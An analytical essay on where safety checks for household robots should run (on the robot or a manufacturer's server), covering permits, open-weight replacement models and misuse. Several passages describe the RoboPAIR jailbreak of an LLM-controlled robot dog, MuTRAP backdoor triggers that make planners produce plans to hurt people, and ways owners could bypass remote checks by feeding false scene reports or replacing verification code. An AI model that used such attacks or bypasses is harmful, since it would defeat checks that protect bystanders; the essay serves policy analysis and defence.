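Few owners have his skills or his patience. Valetudo, free software that replaces a vacuum's cloud connection with local control, is easier. Valetudo's *Supported Robots* includes a Xiaomi model built on the same 3irobotix hardware as the A11. One Hacker News commenter asked how anyone could know that the ready-made Valetudo files were free of "funny business". Another answered that with Valetudo he could cut the robot off from the internet, which the manufacturer's own app did not allow. Most owners will always have to trust somebody else's code,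 but an owner with local control can choose whose code to run and whether the robot can connect to the internet. An owner whose robot is tethered to the cloud depends on one company's continued goodwill. OECD's *Vorwerk Investigated for Disabling AI Services in Neato Robot Vacuums* (2026) records that Italian authorities are investigating Vorwerk for allegedly disabling the vacuums' smart services.

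### What open robotics would mean for misuse

A vacuum can't do much harm, whoever controls it, but advocates of local control also have to defend it for robots with arms, whose owners could delete every safeguard. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and runs an open robotics project called LeRobot, tries to answer the general safety concern in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026). The essay is more about publishing models, code and data than about who controls a finished robot, but an owner needs published software to run a robot without its manufacturer.

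Hugging Face first argues that hardware is the bottleneck, because people can download software in seconds but still need motors, batteries and a factory to build robots. LeRobot gives them learning software and datasets, not a fleet of advanced robots. Hugging Face therefore argues that safety rules should apply at the physical step, as in biology, where it says controls are most effective when a company synthesises genetic sequences, not when a researcher publishes a paper.

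This is a fair answer to the fear that a published model will lead people to build large numbers of humanoids at home, but a poor one to the fear of what customers will do with humanoids they buy, because those customers already have the motors and batteries. The comparison with biology also supports the other side, since gene synthesis companies screen and log their customers' orders. That is closer to a manufacturer checking each plan, or at least each buyer, than to leaving owners unsupervised.

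Hugging Face also argues that secrecy weakens the defenders. People with bad intentions act without permission, while researchers, regulators and journalists can't examine a closed system and must rely on what the company tells them. Cryptographers learned to distrust secret ciphers and to publish their methods so that others could try to break them. The RoboGuard experiments fit this view, since attackers who could see everything about the check did only slightly better than those who couldn't.

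But a check can be open without being under the owner's control. Just as cryptographers publish a method and keep the key secret, a manufacturer could publish the code and rules of its plan check, invite researchers to attack a copy, and still run the working version on its own server. Outsiders would need to confirm that the server runs the published code, which is difficult. Even so, the argument from secrecy counts more against hidden checks than against remote ones.

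The last argument is that the law can punish misuse without a technical lock. Hugging Face accepts the need for some rules, and points out that export controls, weapons treaties and policies on research with military uses already apply to robotics. Criminal law applies too, since hitting someone with a robot arm is still assault. Zittrain would avoid enforcement by design where the authorities can detect most abuses and put them right afterwards. That condition might hold for a robot that spies on a neighbour, if someone finds out, but it fails for one that breaks a neighbour's skull, because no fine or prison sentence undoes the injury and an owner set on violence may not care about the penalty.

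### People who never agreed to the risk

The neighbour is also the biggest problem for the argument from ownership. An owner who deletes the plan check and gets burned chose to take that risk, but a visiting child, a cleaner or a person on the pavement outside did not, and may not know that the check is gone. The principle that "the person beside the robot should have the last word" supports local control only when that person is the owner. If a cleaner is beside the robot, local control gives the last word to an owner who may not be at home.

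People already accept limits on ownership that protect others. A car's owner can't legally remove its brakes and drive it on the road. Likewise, a robot's owner has a strong claim to choose its voice, its tasks and the software that plans them, but a much weaker claim to decide how close it may swing a hot pan to someone else's child.

Advocates of local control can reply that the child's parents haven't agreed to the manufacturer's rules either. The manufacturer has its own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits and selling subscriptions, and the parents can't vote it out. So the bystander's claim shows that owners shouldn't have unlimited authority, but not that manufacturers should. A legislature or a safety regulator would have a better claim to set the limits. It could leave the robots under local control and punish owners who remove the safeguards. Or it could require manufacturers to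 hold the safeguards on their servers. That would protect the child before an accident happens, but it would also give the government the kind of power over people's belongings that Zittrain warned about.

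## The case for dividing safety checks between robot and server

A robot carrying a hot pan needs one check that keeps it from bumping into a child and another that determines whether it should take the pan to the child. These checks can run on different computers. Many robotics engineers would keep collision avoidance on the robot, where it works without a network, and use a server to evaluate the task's purpose. The robot could then still brake during an outage, and someone other than the owner would have some control over harmful tasks.

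### Which checks can wait

A running child covers about three metres a second, so a robot that takes a second to react may react too late. Collision checks have to finish within tens of milliseconds, and checks on grip, force and balance within a few milliseconds. A check of the robot's plan can take a couple of seconds, since the robot hasn't started moving. A check that looks for patterns across many requests, like the burglar's errands spread over a week, can take hours.

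According to *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a reply from the cloud describes the scene when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. If the robot waits for each reply, it adjusts its movements less often, and if it carries on with the last reply, it may be reacting to an outdated scene. Both are dangerous near a child. A judgement about purpose goes out of date much more slowly, because a plan to hurt someone is just as harmful two seconds later.

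Engineers already divide control between robot and server for speed. *RoboECC* (2026) puts the requirement for real-time control at more than 30 actions a second, while an unoptimised VLA produces 3 to 5. One remedy is to have the model produce several movements at a time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a system in which a separate server computes these batches and a program on the robot sends out the commands one by one at a steady rate, even while the next batch is on its way. Because each command is based on slightly old information, the last check before the motors needs fresh sensor readings and belongs on the robot.

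The survey by Qin and colleagues includes checks of both kinds. Safety Chip tests a robot's proposed actions against temporal rules, much as RoboGuard does, and triggers a new proposal if an action violates them. CORE uses the robot's vision to mark out safety regions and filters the controller's commands. Safety Chip could run on a server, but a filter like CORE needs to be close to the motors.

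### A filter that doesn't wait for the planner

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, August 2026) contains the clearest measurements of such a division. The study's software repeatedly chooses the robot's next short movement. A VLA or another planner proposes 16 candidates. A learned model predicts where each would lead over the next two seconds, including the chance of a collision, and ranks them.

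Then a "shield", which is ordinary code with no learned parts, rejects every candidate that fails any of eight tests. The tests cover collisions with surroundings or between the robot's own parts, joint limits, speed, balance, slopes, forbidden areas, and whether the robot could still brake in time afterwards. The robot performs the beginning of the best-ranked candidate that passes, then chooses again. If no candidate passes, it brakes. If braking doesn't solve the problem, it can back up, look for new candidates, or call a human operator.

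A Jetson AGX Orin, the kind of computer robots carry, typically took 590 milliseconds to make the whole decision, which allows fewer than two decisions a second. Moving the predictions to a desktop graphics card on the local network cut this to 165 milliseconds. The shield took 14 milliseconds either way, because it always ran on the robot.

Only those 14 milliseconds are in the safety-critical path, meaning the steps that must finish on time to prevent an accident. The robot never waits for the ranking. If the ranking is too old or the network connection drops, the robot runs the planner's proposals through the shield as usual. A late ranking can make the robot choose a clumsier movement, but not one that the shield forbids. If the shield were late, the robot would have to freeze or move without a check.

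Zhong and colleagues also ran 600 simulated episodes of household-style tasks with each of several versions of the software:

| Version | Completed the task | Had a collision | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Planner and shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Planner and ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Planner, ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The "planner and shield" row shows roughly how the robot performs when the connection drops. It completes fewer tasks and gets stuck almost twice as often, but collisions hardly increase. Zhong and colleagues timed the software on real chips but did not test it on a real robot. Some collisions happened even with the shield on, because it can rule out only dangers included in its model of the robot and the room. It could miss a transparent obstacle, or a person who steps into the robot's path just after the check.

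This is good evidence for keeping physical checks on the robot, but it doesn't settle how to handle harmful purposes. The shield would let a robot carry a crowbar to the neighbour's fence as long as it avoided collisions. The part that Zhong and colleagues moved off the robot only gives advice, which the robot can do without for a while. A server that judges purposes, however, has to be able to forbid a task, so the designer must decide what the robot does when the server doesn't answer.

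### Google's full system and its On-Device model

Google offers a divided system and also a model that can run entirely on the robot. In *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud* (Whitwam, 2025), Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, explains that the full system has one model that reasons about what is safe to do, a VLA that produces possible movements, and a low-level controller that limits things like the force and speed of an arm. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a version in which most of the VLA also ran in the cloud, with a small part on the robot, and the system took about 250 milliseconds to turn an image into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a reasoning model directs the VLA and reasons explicitly about safety violations.

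The On-Device model came out in June 2025. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, recommended it for places with an unreliable connection or none. But it was only a VLA, so developers would have to build in safety themselves, as Whitwam reported. Google advised them to connect it to the Gemini Live API, a streaming connection to Google's models that includes a safety layer, and to add a low-level controller. Following this advice would divide the safety checks between robot and server, but it would also reintroduce the network connection that the On-Device model was built to do without. Of the two safeguards, only the controller would work without a network.

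The missing layer matters because models refuse harmful requests much less often when they control movement directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a simulated test of harmful robot instructions, with results pooled across seven leading models. The models refused 73% of the time when a user made the request in text, 25% when the model wrote a program for the robot, and 18–19% when it set the position of the robot's hand or the angles of its joints. These general-purpose models could have refused in words. A VLA that outputs only numbers for movements can't explain a refusal, so something else has to judge the request.

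The low-level controller matters because a robot can do what its user wanted and still be dangerous. The same survey cites a benchmark in which models succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of episodes. A server that approved the purpose of each task would not have prevented the unsafe behavior.

### What the July 2026 model card changed

Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's uses and limits, recommends adding a reasoning model and low-level controllers. In the new card published with On-Device 2 on 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind keeps this advice, adds balance to the controllers' tasks, and recommends separate safety mechanisms designed for the particular hardware.

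According to the new card, Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place. The card excludes the risks of robots that move around, so it would not cover a household robot that carries a pan from the stove to the table.

The 2025 card listed misuse as a risk, along with new ways of jailbreaking robots. The 2026 card no longer lists misuse. According to that card, a model limited to physical actions avoids most of the usual risks of generated text. That's true, but the model can still cause harm through the movements it produces. Google DeepMind did test the new model for safety on particular robots, and the measures it names are collision rates, quality of motion and performance in unfamiliar conditions.

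The reasoning model that a developer would add has changed more. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 works through the Live API, so a developer can now use a single connection both to plan the robot's actions and to judge those plans. This is convenient, but it removes the separation that protected RoboGuard, whose trusted model never received the user's request. Google DeepMind is at least measuring the planner's judgment. Parada says its new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests, among other things, whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

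Developers generally can use ER 2 on Google's servers, but only "trusted testers" can get On-Device 2. This looks like Shevlane's structured access, because Google can withdraw a model on its own servers at any time but would find it much harder to recall one that runs on other people's robots. Difficulty of recall can't be Google's only reason for limiting access, though, since it also restricts its larger VLA to early-access partners.

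Most of the responsibility for safety falls on whoever builds or operates the robot. Google's developer guide *Gemini Robotics ER* says "it is your responsibility to maintain a safe environment around the robot." Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers version 1.5, says the models are designed to stop work when people come close, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

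The terms for the current reasoning model are stricter still. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses, including healthcare and other settings where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Google therefore recommends a reasoning model as a layer of safety but doesn't let customers rely on its newest one where safety is critical. These two positions are consistent only if the reasoning model is an extra layer, and the robot's own controllers and hardware can prevent injuries when it fails.

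### How long a permit should last

One way to decide what a robot does when it can't reach the server is to give it a permit that limits how long it can work alone.

Suppose a permit lasts T hours and the robot renews it every r hours. The worst time for the connection to fail is just before a renewal, when the permit has T − r hours left. If the robot keeps trying to reconnect, its permit won't expire during any outage shorter than T − r hours.

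Suppose the manufacturer withdraws access just after the robot renews its permit. If the robot receives no further messages, it can keep working for up to T hours, the length of its permit. A robot that renews a 24-hour permit every hour can work through any outage shorter than 23 hours, but a dangerous owner could keep using it for up to 24 hours after access is withdrawn.

| Permit lasts | Robot renews it every | Survives any outage shorter than | May continue after withdrawal for up to |
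|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |

Whether a manufacturer chooses a short permit or a long one will depend on whether it cares more about enforcement or about keeping robots working. No choice of T and r gives both long survival and quick withdrawal, because the two figures in each row always differ by r. The tradeoff exists because a robot that receives no messages can't tell whether a storm has cut the phone line or its owner has unplugged the router. Renewing more often hardly helps. Renewing the 24-hour permit every six minutes instead of every hour would add less than an hour of protection against outages and require ten times as many requests.

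The manufacturer can stop a robot sooner if it stays connected. It could cancel the robot's permit at the next renewal instead of letting it run out, so in the 24-hour example a connected robot would stop within an hour. This would work well against a flaw that owners want fixed, or an owner who doesn't know that the manufacturer has noticed the misuse. But an owner who expects to lose access can disconnect the robot first and use the time left on the permit, which could be up to a day and long enough for an attack.

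One compromise is to give different actions different permits. A robot might need a new permit every month to vacuum and fold laundry, but every hour to use a knife or lift a person. An outage would barely affect most households. It would be much worse for someone who relies on the robot to get out of bed, yet lifting a person is one of the riskiest things a household robot could do. An expired permit shouldn't switch off the robot's collision checks or make it drop a pan it is carrying, and a legged robot has to get into a stable position before it can stop.

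Software for this kind of permit exists only in an early form. In the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a developer presents RLSOK, an open-source program meant to check, just before a robot receives a command, that the robot's software is still approved and its configuration hasn't changed. The developer stresses that it doesn't replace emergency stops. In a later test on simulated hardware, RLSOK detected that the developer had swapped the robot's controller, but the test sent no commands to a robot. RLSOK illustrates the idea but provides no evidence that permits would work reliably in a home.

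### What each side still objects to

Advocates of the tether object that an owner can still remove the safety checks on the robot. Zhong and colleagues' shield, which is meant to prevent collisions, is a program that someone with root access can delete. An owner would have to delete it to make the robot hit somebody. The server might never detect the deletion, since the owner could submit a harmless plan or none at all. With something like On-Device 2, all the software that turns instructions into movements is already on the robot, so the owner could give it instructions without using any reasoning model.

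The objection is weaker for owners who mean no harm. An owner annoyed by the manufacturer's rules may want to remove the plan check but has little reason to remove the software that stops the robot from walking into furniture. If the two are separate programs, the owner can delete the first and keep the second. Hardware limits, such as motors too weak to break a bone, would also remain in place after a change of software, though they would reduce the useful work the robot could do.

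Advocates of local control object that the remote part still needs a connection. Dividing the checks reduces what an outage can stop, but an owner still can't fully use a robot whose permit has expired. It also doesn't help when the server is working but gives the wrong answer. Good collision avoidance doesn't help the daughter beside the burning stove if a remote check has rejected her plan.

Supporters of cloud and local control both want braking handled on the robot, so they can easily agree on much of how to divide the safety checks. They still disagree about who should judge the purpose of a task and whether that judgement should be able to stop an owner who rejects it, and faster chips and better networks won't resolve this disagreement.

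### Who else could hold the check

A company other than the manufacturer can hold the remote part. In a demonstration that Hansen and Xu describe, a Spot robot built by Boston Dynamics fetches a snack under the direction of ER 2, a planning model run by Google. This divides the power between two companies, but the owner then depends on both. Google has already shut down the previous reasoning model, ER 1.6, and set its retirement for 31 August, about a month after ER 2 came out. Any developer who used ER 1.6 to check plans had to move to a new model on Google's schedule.

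An employer could run the plan check instead. Suppose a hotel buys twenty cleaning robots and runs the check on a server in its basement. The hotel has local control and can correct a bad rule the same afternoon without waiting for the manufacturer. Its cleaners can't delete the check, so for them it works like a tether. This protects guests from staff who misuse a robot, but it doesn't stop the hotel from using the robots to spy on staff or running them fast enough to hurt someone.

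A hospital has an even better reason to run its own check, because its staff know things that a distant manufacturer doesn't. Holding down someone's arm might be an assault in a living room but a normal part of drawing a child's blood in a clinic. The hospital could let a senior nurse override a rule and keep a record of each override. It would need staff to maintain the system, and a model whose terms permit the work. ER 2's terms rule out safety-critical use in healthcare, so the hospital might run an open-weight model on its own server, which would also keep video of patients inside the building.

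These arrangements work because the institution owns the robot and somebody else uses it. In a home, the owner and the user are usually the same person, and a check on the owner's server can't restrain the owner. An independent body, such as a safety institute or a non-profit, could run the check for home robots instead. It would have no subscriptions to sell and no reason to disable a vacuum because its owner blocked telemetry. It could also issue permits without running the robot's model or seeing inside the house, since renewing a permit requires little more than the robot's identity and a record of whether anyone has withdrawn its access. But it would then have to rely on the police, the manufacturer or the neighbours to report misuse.

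Owners also couldn't be free to choose any body, because a dangerous owner would pick one that approves everything. Somebody would have to decide which bodies qualify, and a government that did so would gain some of the influence over private belongings that worried Zittrain. If a single body served every manufacturer, one mistake could stop more robots than any one company has in its fleet.

The manufacturer and the independent body could share the decision to suspend a robot. The manufacturer might be able to suspend it for a day on its own, but need the body's agreement to extend the suspension. An owner in a dispute like MSCHF's would then get a hearing from someone other than the manufacturer. But a robot with a 24-hour permit could keep working through the whole day of the suspension if its owner had disconnected it.

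## Whether an owner can get round a check held on a server

An owner can't delete a check on the manufacturer's server, but may not need to. The robot can move without the check's approval if the owner replaces the served model with another, or if the motors accept commands that never went through the check. The check can also approve a harmful plan because somebody gave it misleading input.

If a robot relies on a model that runs on a server, its owner has to find a replacement model to get round a check held there. An owner can avoid a remote plan check without a new model if the robot has its own planner and will carry out unapproved plans. Similarly, a permit achieves nothing if the robot keeps working after it expires. Any check can also misjudge a plan's purpose, whether it runs on a server or on the robot.

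### How good the replacement models are

An open-weight model could have replaced ChatGPT in the voice-controlled rifle, because turning a gun left or right takes little intelligence. A household robot has to do much more. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models as robot controllers. The models tested from versions 3.5 to 3.7 completed no tasks, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, completed 25.0%.

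The tasks came from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks that test skills including precision, memory and long sequences of steps. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that in early August the top-ranked policy on the RoboDojo leaderboard succeeded in 14.9% of attempts. By November the open-weight models Qwen and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had both passed that figure without any training on robots, DeepSeek with 21.4%. But OpenAI's served model GPT-6 Astra reached 46.7% with the same software, about twice the 22.48% that Qin and colleagues cite for it.

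GPT-6 Astra improved so much because Yuan and colleagues wrote better software to connect it to the robot. Such software gives the model camera images and tools for moving the arms, then reports what happened. With the RoboDojo team's software, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 0.8% of the tasks. In *HexaShell*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) got GPT-6 Astra to 69.9% with their own software, and to 85.0% by adding about a page of notes for most tasks. An owner could combine better software with a model downloaded months earlier, and no manufacturer could take either away.

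Open-weight models also work on real robots. Yuan and colleagues tested two models on 19 tasks with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.5 out of 100, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 53.5. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), both models succeeded every time at an easier job, packing four objects into a box, though Qwen, running locally, took longer.

Anyone with a copy of a model can also train it further. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3.8-27B in simulation, rewarding it only when it completed a task. Its success rate on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. They then tested it on lifting objects and pushing three blocks into a row with a real two-armed robot of a type it had never trained on. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while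 the original model failed in all 30.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, three of them open-weight, on planning and on handling objects, and found a wider gap.

| Test | Best served model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 42 simulated tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, 46.7% | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 25.0%; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 21.4% |
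| 19 real tasks, score out of 100 (Yuan and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, 80.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 53.5 |
| LIBERO, simulated (Tang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, 80.6% | Retrained Qwen3.8-27B, 74.4% |
| 157 planning tasks (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, 80.3% | 19.1% to 31.2% |
| 182 object-handling tasks (Huang and colleagues) | Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 47.8% | 9.9% to 20.9% |

Served models are not always ahead of open-weight ones. In Huang and colleagues' object-handling tests, Alibaba's served model Qwen-Max scored 9.3%, slightly below every open-weight model tested.

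An owner could also install an open VLA, but it would be a poor substitute for a planner. In *LM-X* (2026), two VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, averaged 50.7% and 36.4% on seven real tasks after training on demonstrations of those tasks. Tang and colleagues cite results in which π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 0.75% when it had to do a different task in a familiar scene, and tended to repeat the task it had already learned. A VLA like this can do a job it has been shown, but can't reliably follow new instructions.

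The computers these models need range from a laptop to data-centre hardware. Tang and colleagues' model can run on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, or on a laptop with an M5 Max chip. Both versions use compressed weights, which make the model less accurate, and the success rates above come from the uncompressed model. The model also reasons at length before every move, which at the speeds Tang and colleagues measured would take an average of about 15 seconds on the graphics card and about a minute on the laptop. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on H100 chips and most of its other open-weight models on B200s, which are data-centre chips that few households own. But an owner could rent computing power instead. Yuan and colleagues estimate that an attempt at a task costs $1.09 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at online prices, compared with $21.29 for GPT-6 Astra.

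### What a tether prevents and what it only delays

Owners who give up the served model lose the most performance on tasks that are long or need precision. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 39.6% of the long tasks and 20.8% of the precision tasks, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 6.3% and 2.1%. So a tether still makes it much harder to get a robot to do something complicated and harmful without a person steering it.

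That protection is probably temporary. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older served model, completed 19.2% of the tasks in a smaller run of the same test, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has already scored higher. If open-weight models keep catching up at this pace, they will probably match today's GPT-6 Astra within months or a few years. Served models will have improved by then too, but an owner who only needs what GPT-6 Astra can do now will no longer need a server. Keeping the model on a server therefore delays complicated misuse, and a manufacturer or a government could use that time to find another safeguard.

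A check held on a server may not delay simple misuse. With models that people can download today, a robot can pick up an object and put it somewhere else, at least some of the time. A person can also steer the robot by hand without a model, as the engineer who revived his iLife vacuum did with a joystick.

Low success rates also offer less protection than they seem to, because an owner can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 25% per attempt, five attempts give a 76% chance. The real chance is often lower, because a robot that can't grip a thin handle will fail every time. Some crimes also allow only one attempt, because a victim who sees a robot fumble with a knife will leave the room.

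A tether gives more lasting protection against people who can't change the robot's software, or won't bother. A visiting teenager, a burglar, or an owner who loses their temper would have to use the robot as it is. Better open-weight models won't help them unless somebody has already installed one on the robot.

### What the motors will obey

A replacement model is useful only if the robot will carry out its commands. In Tang and colleagues' system, the model only names the next position for the robot's hand, and the robot's own controller works out the joint angles and moves the arm. The researchers used the same arrangement with three kinds of arm, changing little more than the description of the robot in the prompt. The controllers carried out any position they received, regardless of its source. Researchers need that flexibility, but on a household robot it would let the owner skip a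 remote check of the robot's plans.

A manufacturer could close this gap by building a controller that blocks any movement that lacks a signed approval from the server. The signature is hard to forge, but the program that verifies it runs on the robot, so an owner with root access could replace that program. If the manufacturer locks the program into a tamper-resistant chip, the owner has to defeat the chip or replace the electronics that drive the motors.

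A remote plan check is therefore only as strong as the part of the robot that blocks unapproved plans. This weakens the case for the tether, because the owner has access to that part even though the rules on the server are out of reach. A manufacturer with a lock good enough to enforce a remote check could use the same lock to protect a check on the robot. The server would still make it easier to correct the rules and compare requests across the fleet, but it would do little more than a local check to restrain a determined owner.

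How much work an owner faces depends on the robot. A robot vacuum has two driven wheels and can't fall over, so one engineer could write new software for it. A two-legged robot needs a controller that adjusts its balance many times a second, which is much harder to write.

### How somebody can mislead a check

A user can trick a robot's language model into causing harm even when the model runs on a remote server. In an early case, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, used the automated attack RoboPAIR on a Unitree Go2 robot dog controlled this way. The robot carried out the harmful action in all 35 attempts, compared with 3 of 35 when they asked directly. Defences have since improved. RoboGuard, for example, cut RoboPAIR's success rate on another robot's planner from 92.3% to 2.3%.

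A second weakness is that a remote check relies on what the robot reports, which better reasoning can't fix. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* gives the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in an open space but disastrous near a cliff or a person. The server can distinguish these cases only if the robot's report includes the cliff or the person. A dirty camera or an old map can leave them out by accident. An owner with root access could leave them out on purpose, and the server would then approve a plan based on a false description of the robot's surroundings.

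A manufacturer could make this harder by having a chip inside the camera sign each image. The server could then verify that the image came from that camera and that nobody had altered it. The image still wouldn't show what was behind the robot or what was in the cup it was carrying.

### The risk to an owner who installs someone else's model

An owner who replaces a robot's cloud-tethered software has to trust whoever made the replacement, and that person may have tampered with it. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University study accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, showed how hard this could be to notice. The researchers altered robot-planning software so that it made ordinary plans unless it received a hidden trigger word, such as the made-up word "herical", which made it produce a plan to hurt somebody.

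They put poisoned examples in the training data for a small set of extra parameters that adapts the main language model to a particular job, and left the main model unchanged. Across seven models, the triggers produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. On requests without a trigger, the planners behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time. They were also about as good at simulated household tasks as before, so an owner who tried the software for a week would probably be satisfied with it. The planner based on Llama-2-7B, for example, averaged 70.7% after the attack and 68.8% without it.

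The attack also worked with many triggers at once. When the researchers planted 20 of them, even the least effective one worked 98.1% of the time, and ordinary words set off a harmful plan in only 1.6% of cases. They also ran the planner on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the planner planned to pick up the knife and cut the hand.

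The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so the attack may not work as well on the much larger models that now control robots best. Keeping the main model with the manufacturer doesn't rule out the attack. In the scenario that Al Nahian and colleagues describe, the main model stays untouched on a central server while the robot uses the poisoned extra parameters. The owner of a tethered robot may still have a separate check that examines the finished plan, regardless of which word produced it.

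Several of the same researchers built a check of this kind, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. This is difficult because steps that are dangerous together can be far apart in the plan. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with harmless steps in between. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the house, then goes through the plan one action at a time, recording what each action changes.

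The researchers tested the check by inserting harmful behaviour into copies of 750 ordinary household plans. They also tried a simpler check in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Simple check: harmful plans caught | Simple check: alarms that were correct | PROTEA: harmful plans caught | PROTEA: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |
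| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |

The simpler check worked better for these three judges. Checking plans step by step made them flag harmless actions, such as throwing away clean towels or walking towards a bin. Weaker judges gained more from PROTEA. Phi-4, for example, caught only 50.7% of harmful plans with the simple check and substantially more with PROTEA.

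An owner doesn't need the manufacturer for this kind of defence. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model, and Altaweel and colleagues ran it on their own local servers. But they inserted the harmful steps themselves and didn't test PROTEA on plans produced by the hidden triggers. They also assume that the check receives a correct description of the robot's surroundings, so PROTEA depends on the robot's report as much as any check run on a manufacturer's server does.

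### Whether it is enough to stop casual misuse

Advocates of the tether can argue that it is useful even though experts will get round it, because most people who might misuse a robot aren't experts. Someone who makes a cruel request in anger and gets a refusal may calm down before working out how to install another model. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the Go2 refused 32 of the 35 direct requests, even though its language model was apparently GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. A safeguard that prevents some injuries is worth having if it doesn't cause too much trouble for everyone else.

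This is a good reply, but it assumes that getting round the check stays difficult. One expert can do the hard part and publish the result, and then other owners only have to follow the instructions. This has already happened with robot vacuums, whose owners can install Valetudo without working out how it was made. The manufacturer can fix the flaw the expert used, but an owner who has disconnected the robot won't receive the fix.

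The reply applies equally to a check that runs on the robot. A teenager or an angry owner who can't install a new model probably can't delete a local plan check either, especially if a locked start-up program protects it. Advocates of a server need to show that it stops people whom a local check wouldn't.

False alarms also give harmless owners a reason to learn how to avoid the check. If a household gives its robot 20 harmless tasks a day and the check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless plans, the household would get a wrong refusal about every five days. Some owners would put up with that, but others would look for replacement software.

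Data on how owners respond to refusals could settle much of this. A manufacturer could have independent reviewers sort a sample of refused plans into harmful and harmless ones, then record whether each owner gave up, reworded the request or disconnected the robot. The reply would look strong if nearly everyone with a harmful request gave up, and weak if the people with harmful requests were the ones who disconnected.

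The manufacturer's own records wouldn't be enough to estimate how many owners disconnect their robots, because a disconnected robot sends no data, whether it is running a new model, broken or in a cupboard. Anonymous surveys, repair shops and download counts for replacement software could help. The surveys should also cover why owners disconnected and whether they kept the collision checks, because an owner who disconnected for privacy and kept those checks is much less worrying than one who removed everything.

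The most useful trial would compare the same robot with the plan check on a server and with it on board. Researchers would have to assign buyers a version at random, since cautious people might choose the tether and have fewer accidents anyway. They would then count injuries in both groups, including those caused by robots whose owners had removed the check. Deliberate attacks may be too rare for such a trial to measure. If one robot in 100,000 were used to attack someone each year and the server made no difference, a year-long trial with 100,000 robots in each group would produce about one attack per group, too few to distinguish a better check from chance. The trial could still measure minor injuries and how many owners had removed each kind of check after a year.

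## What happens when the network, the server or the company fails

A tether also affects owners who never try to bypass it. Every request has to travel to a server and back, and the robot has to do something if the answer comes late or never comes.

### Delay on a working connection

On a good connection, a remote server may respond as quickly as a computer on the robot. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a navigation model that takes camera images and an instruction and returns eight waypoints for the robot to move through. The team used a version with 4 billion parameters to control a Unitree Go2 robot dog, running it either on a remote server, to which the dog sent compressed images, or on a Jetson Thor computer on the dog, with the model's weights compressed for speed. The server took an average of 196 milliseconds, including network time, and the onboard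 computer took 204.

These measured times show that a faster chip can make up for the distance. But remote reply times varied more, and some replies arrived very late, so the Qwen Team considers the onboard version more reliable for urgent tasks such as following a moving person.

The longest reply delays matter more than the average delay. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers about 0.2 metres in 196 milliseconds. If one reply takes five seconds and the robot keeps moving while it waits, it covers 5 metres, enough to cross most living rooms. Sending the robot a short list of waypoints can limit this distance, because it stops at the last one.

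Whether a server is faster depends on the network as well as the chips. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimated this with a program called VLA-Perf, which calculates times instead of measuring them. For each step of a model, it works out how long the chip needs for the arithmetic and how long it needs to fetch the data from memory, and takes the longer of the two. It adds up the steps, and for a server it also adds the network's delay and the time needed to send the data. A server therefore wins when

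time on the server + time on the network < time on the robot.

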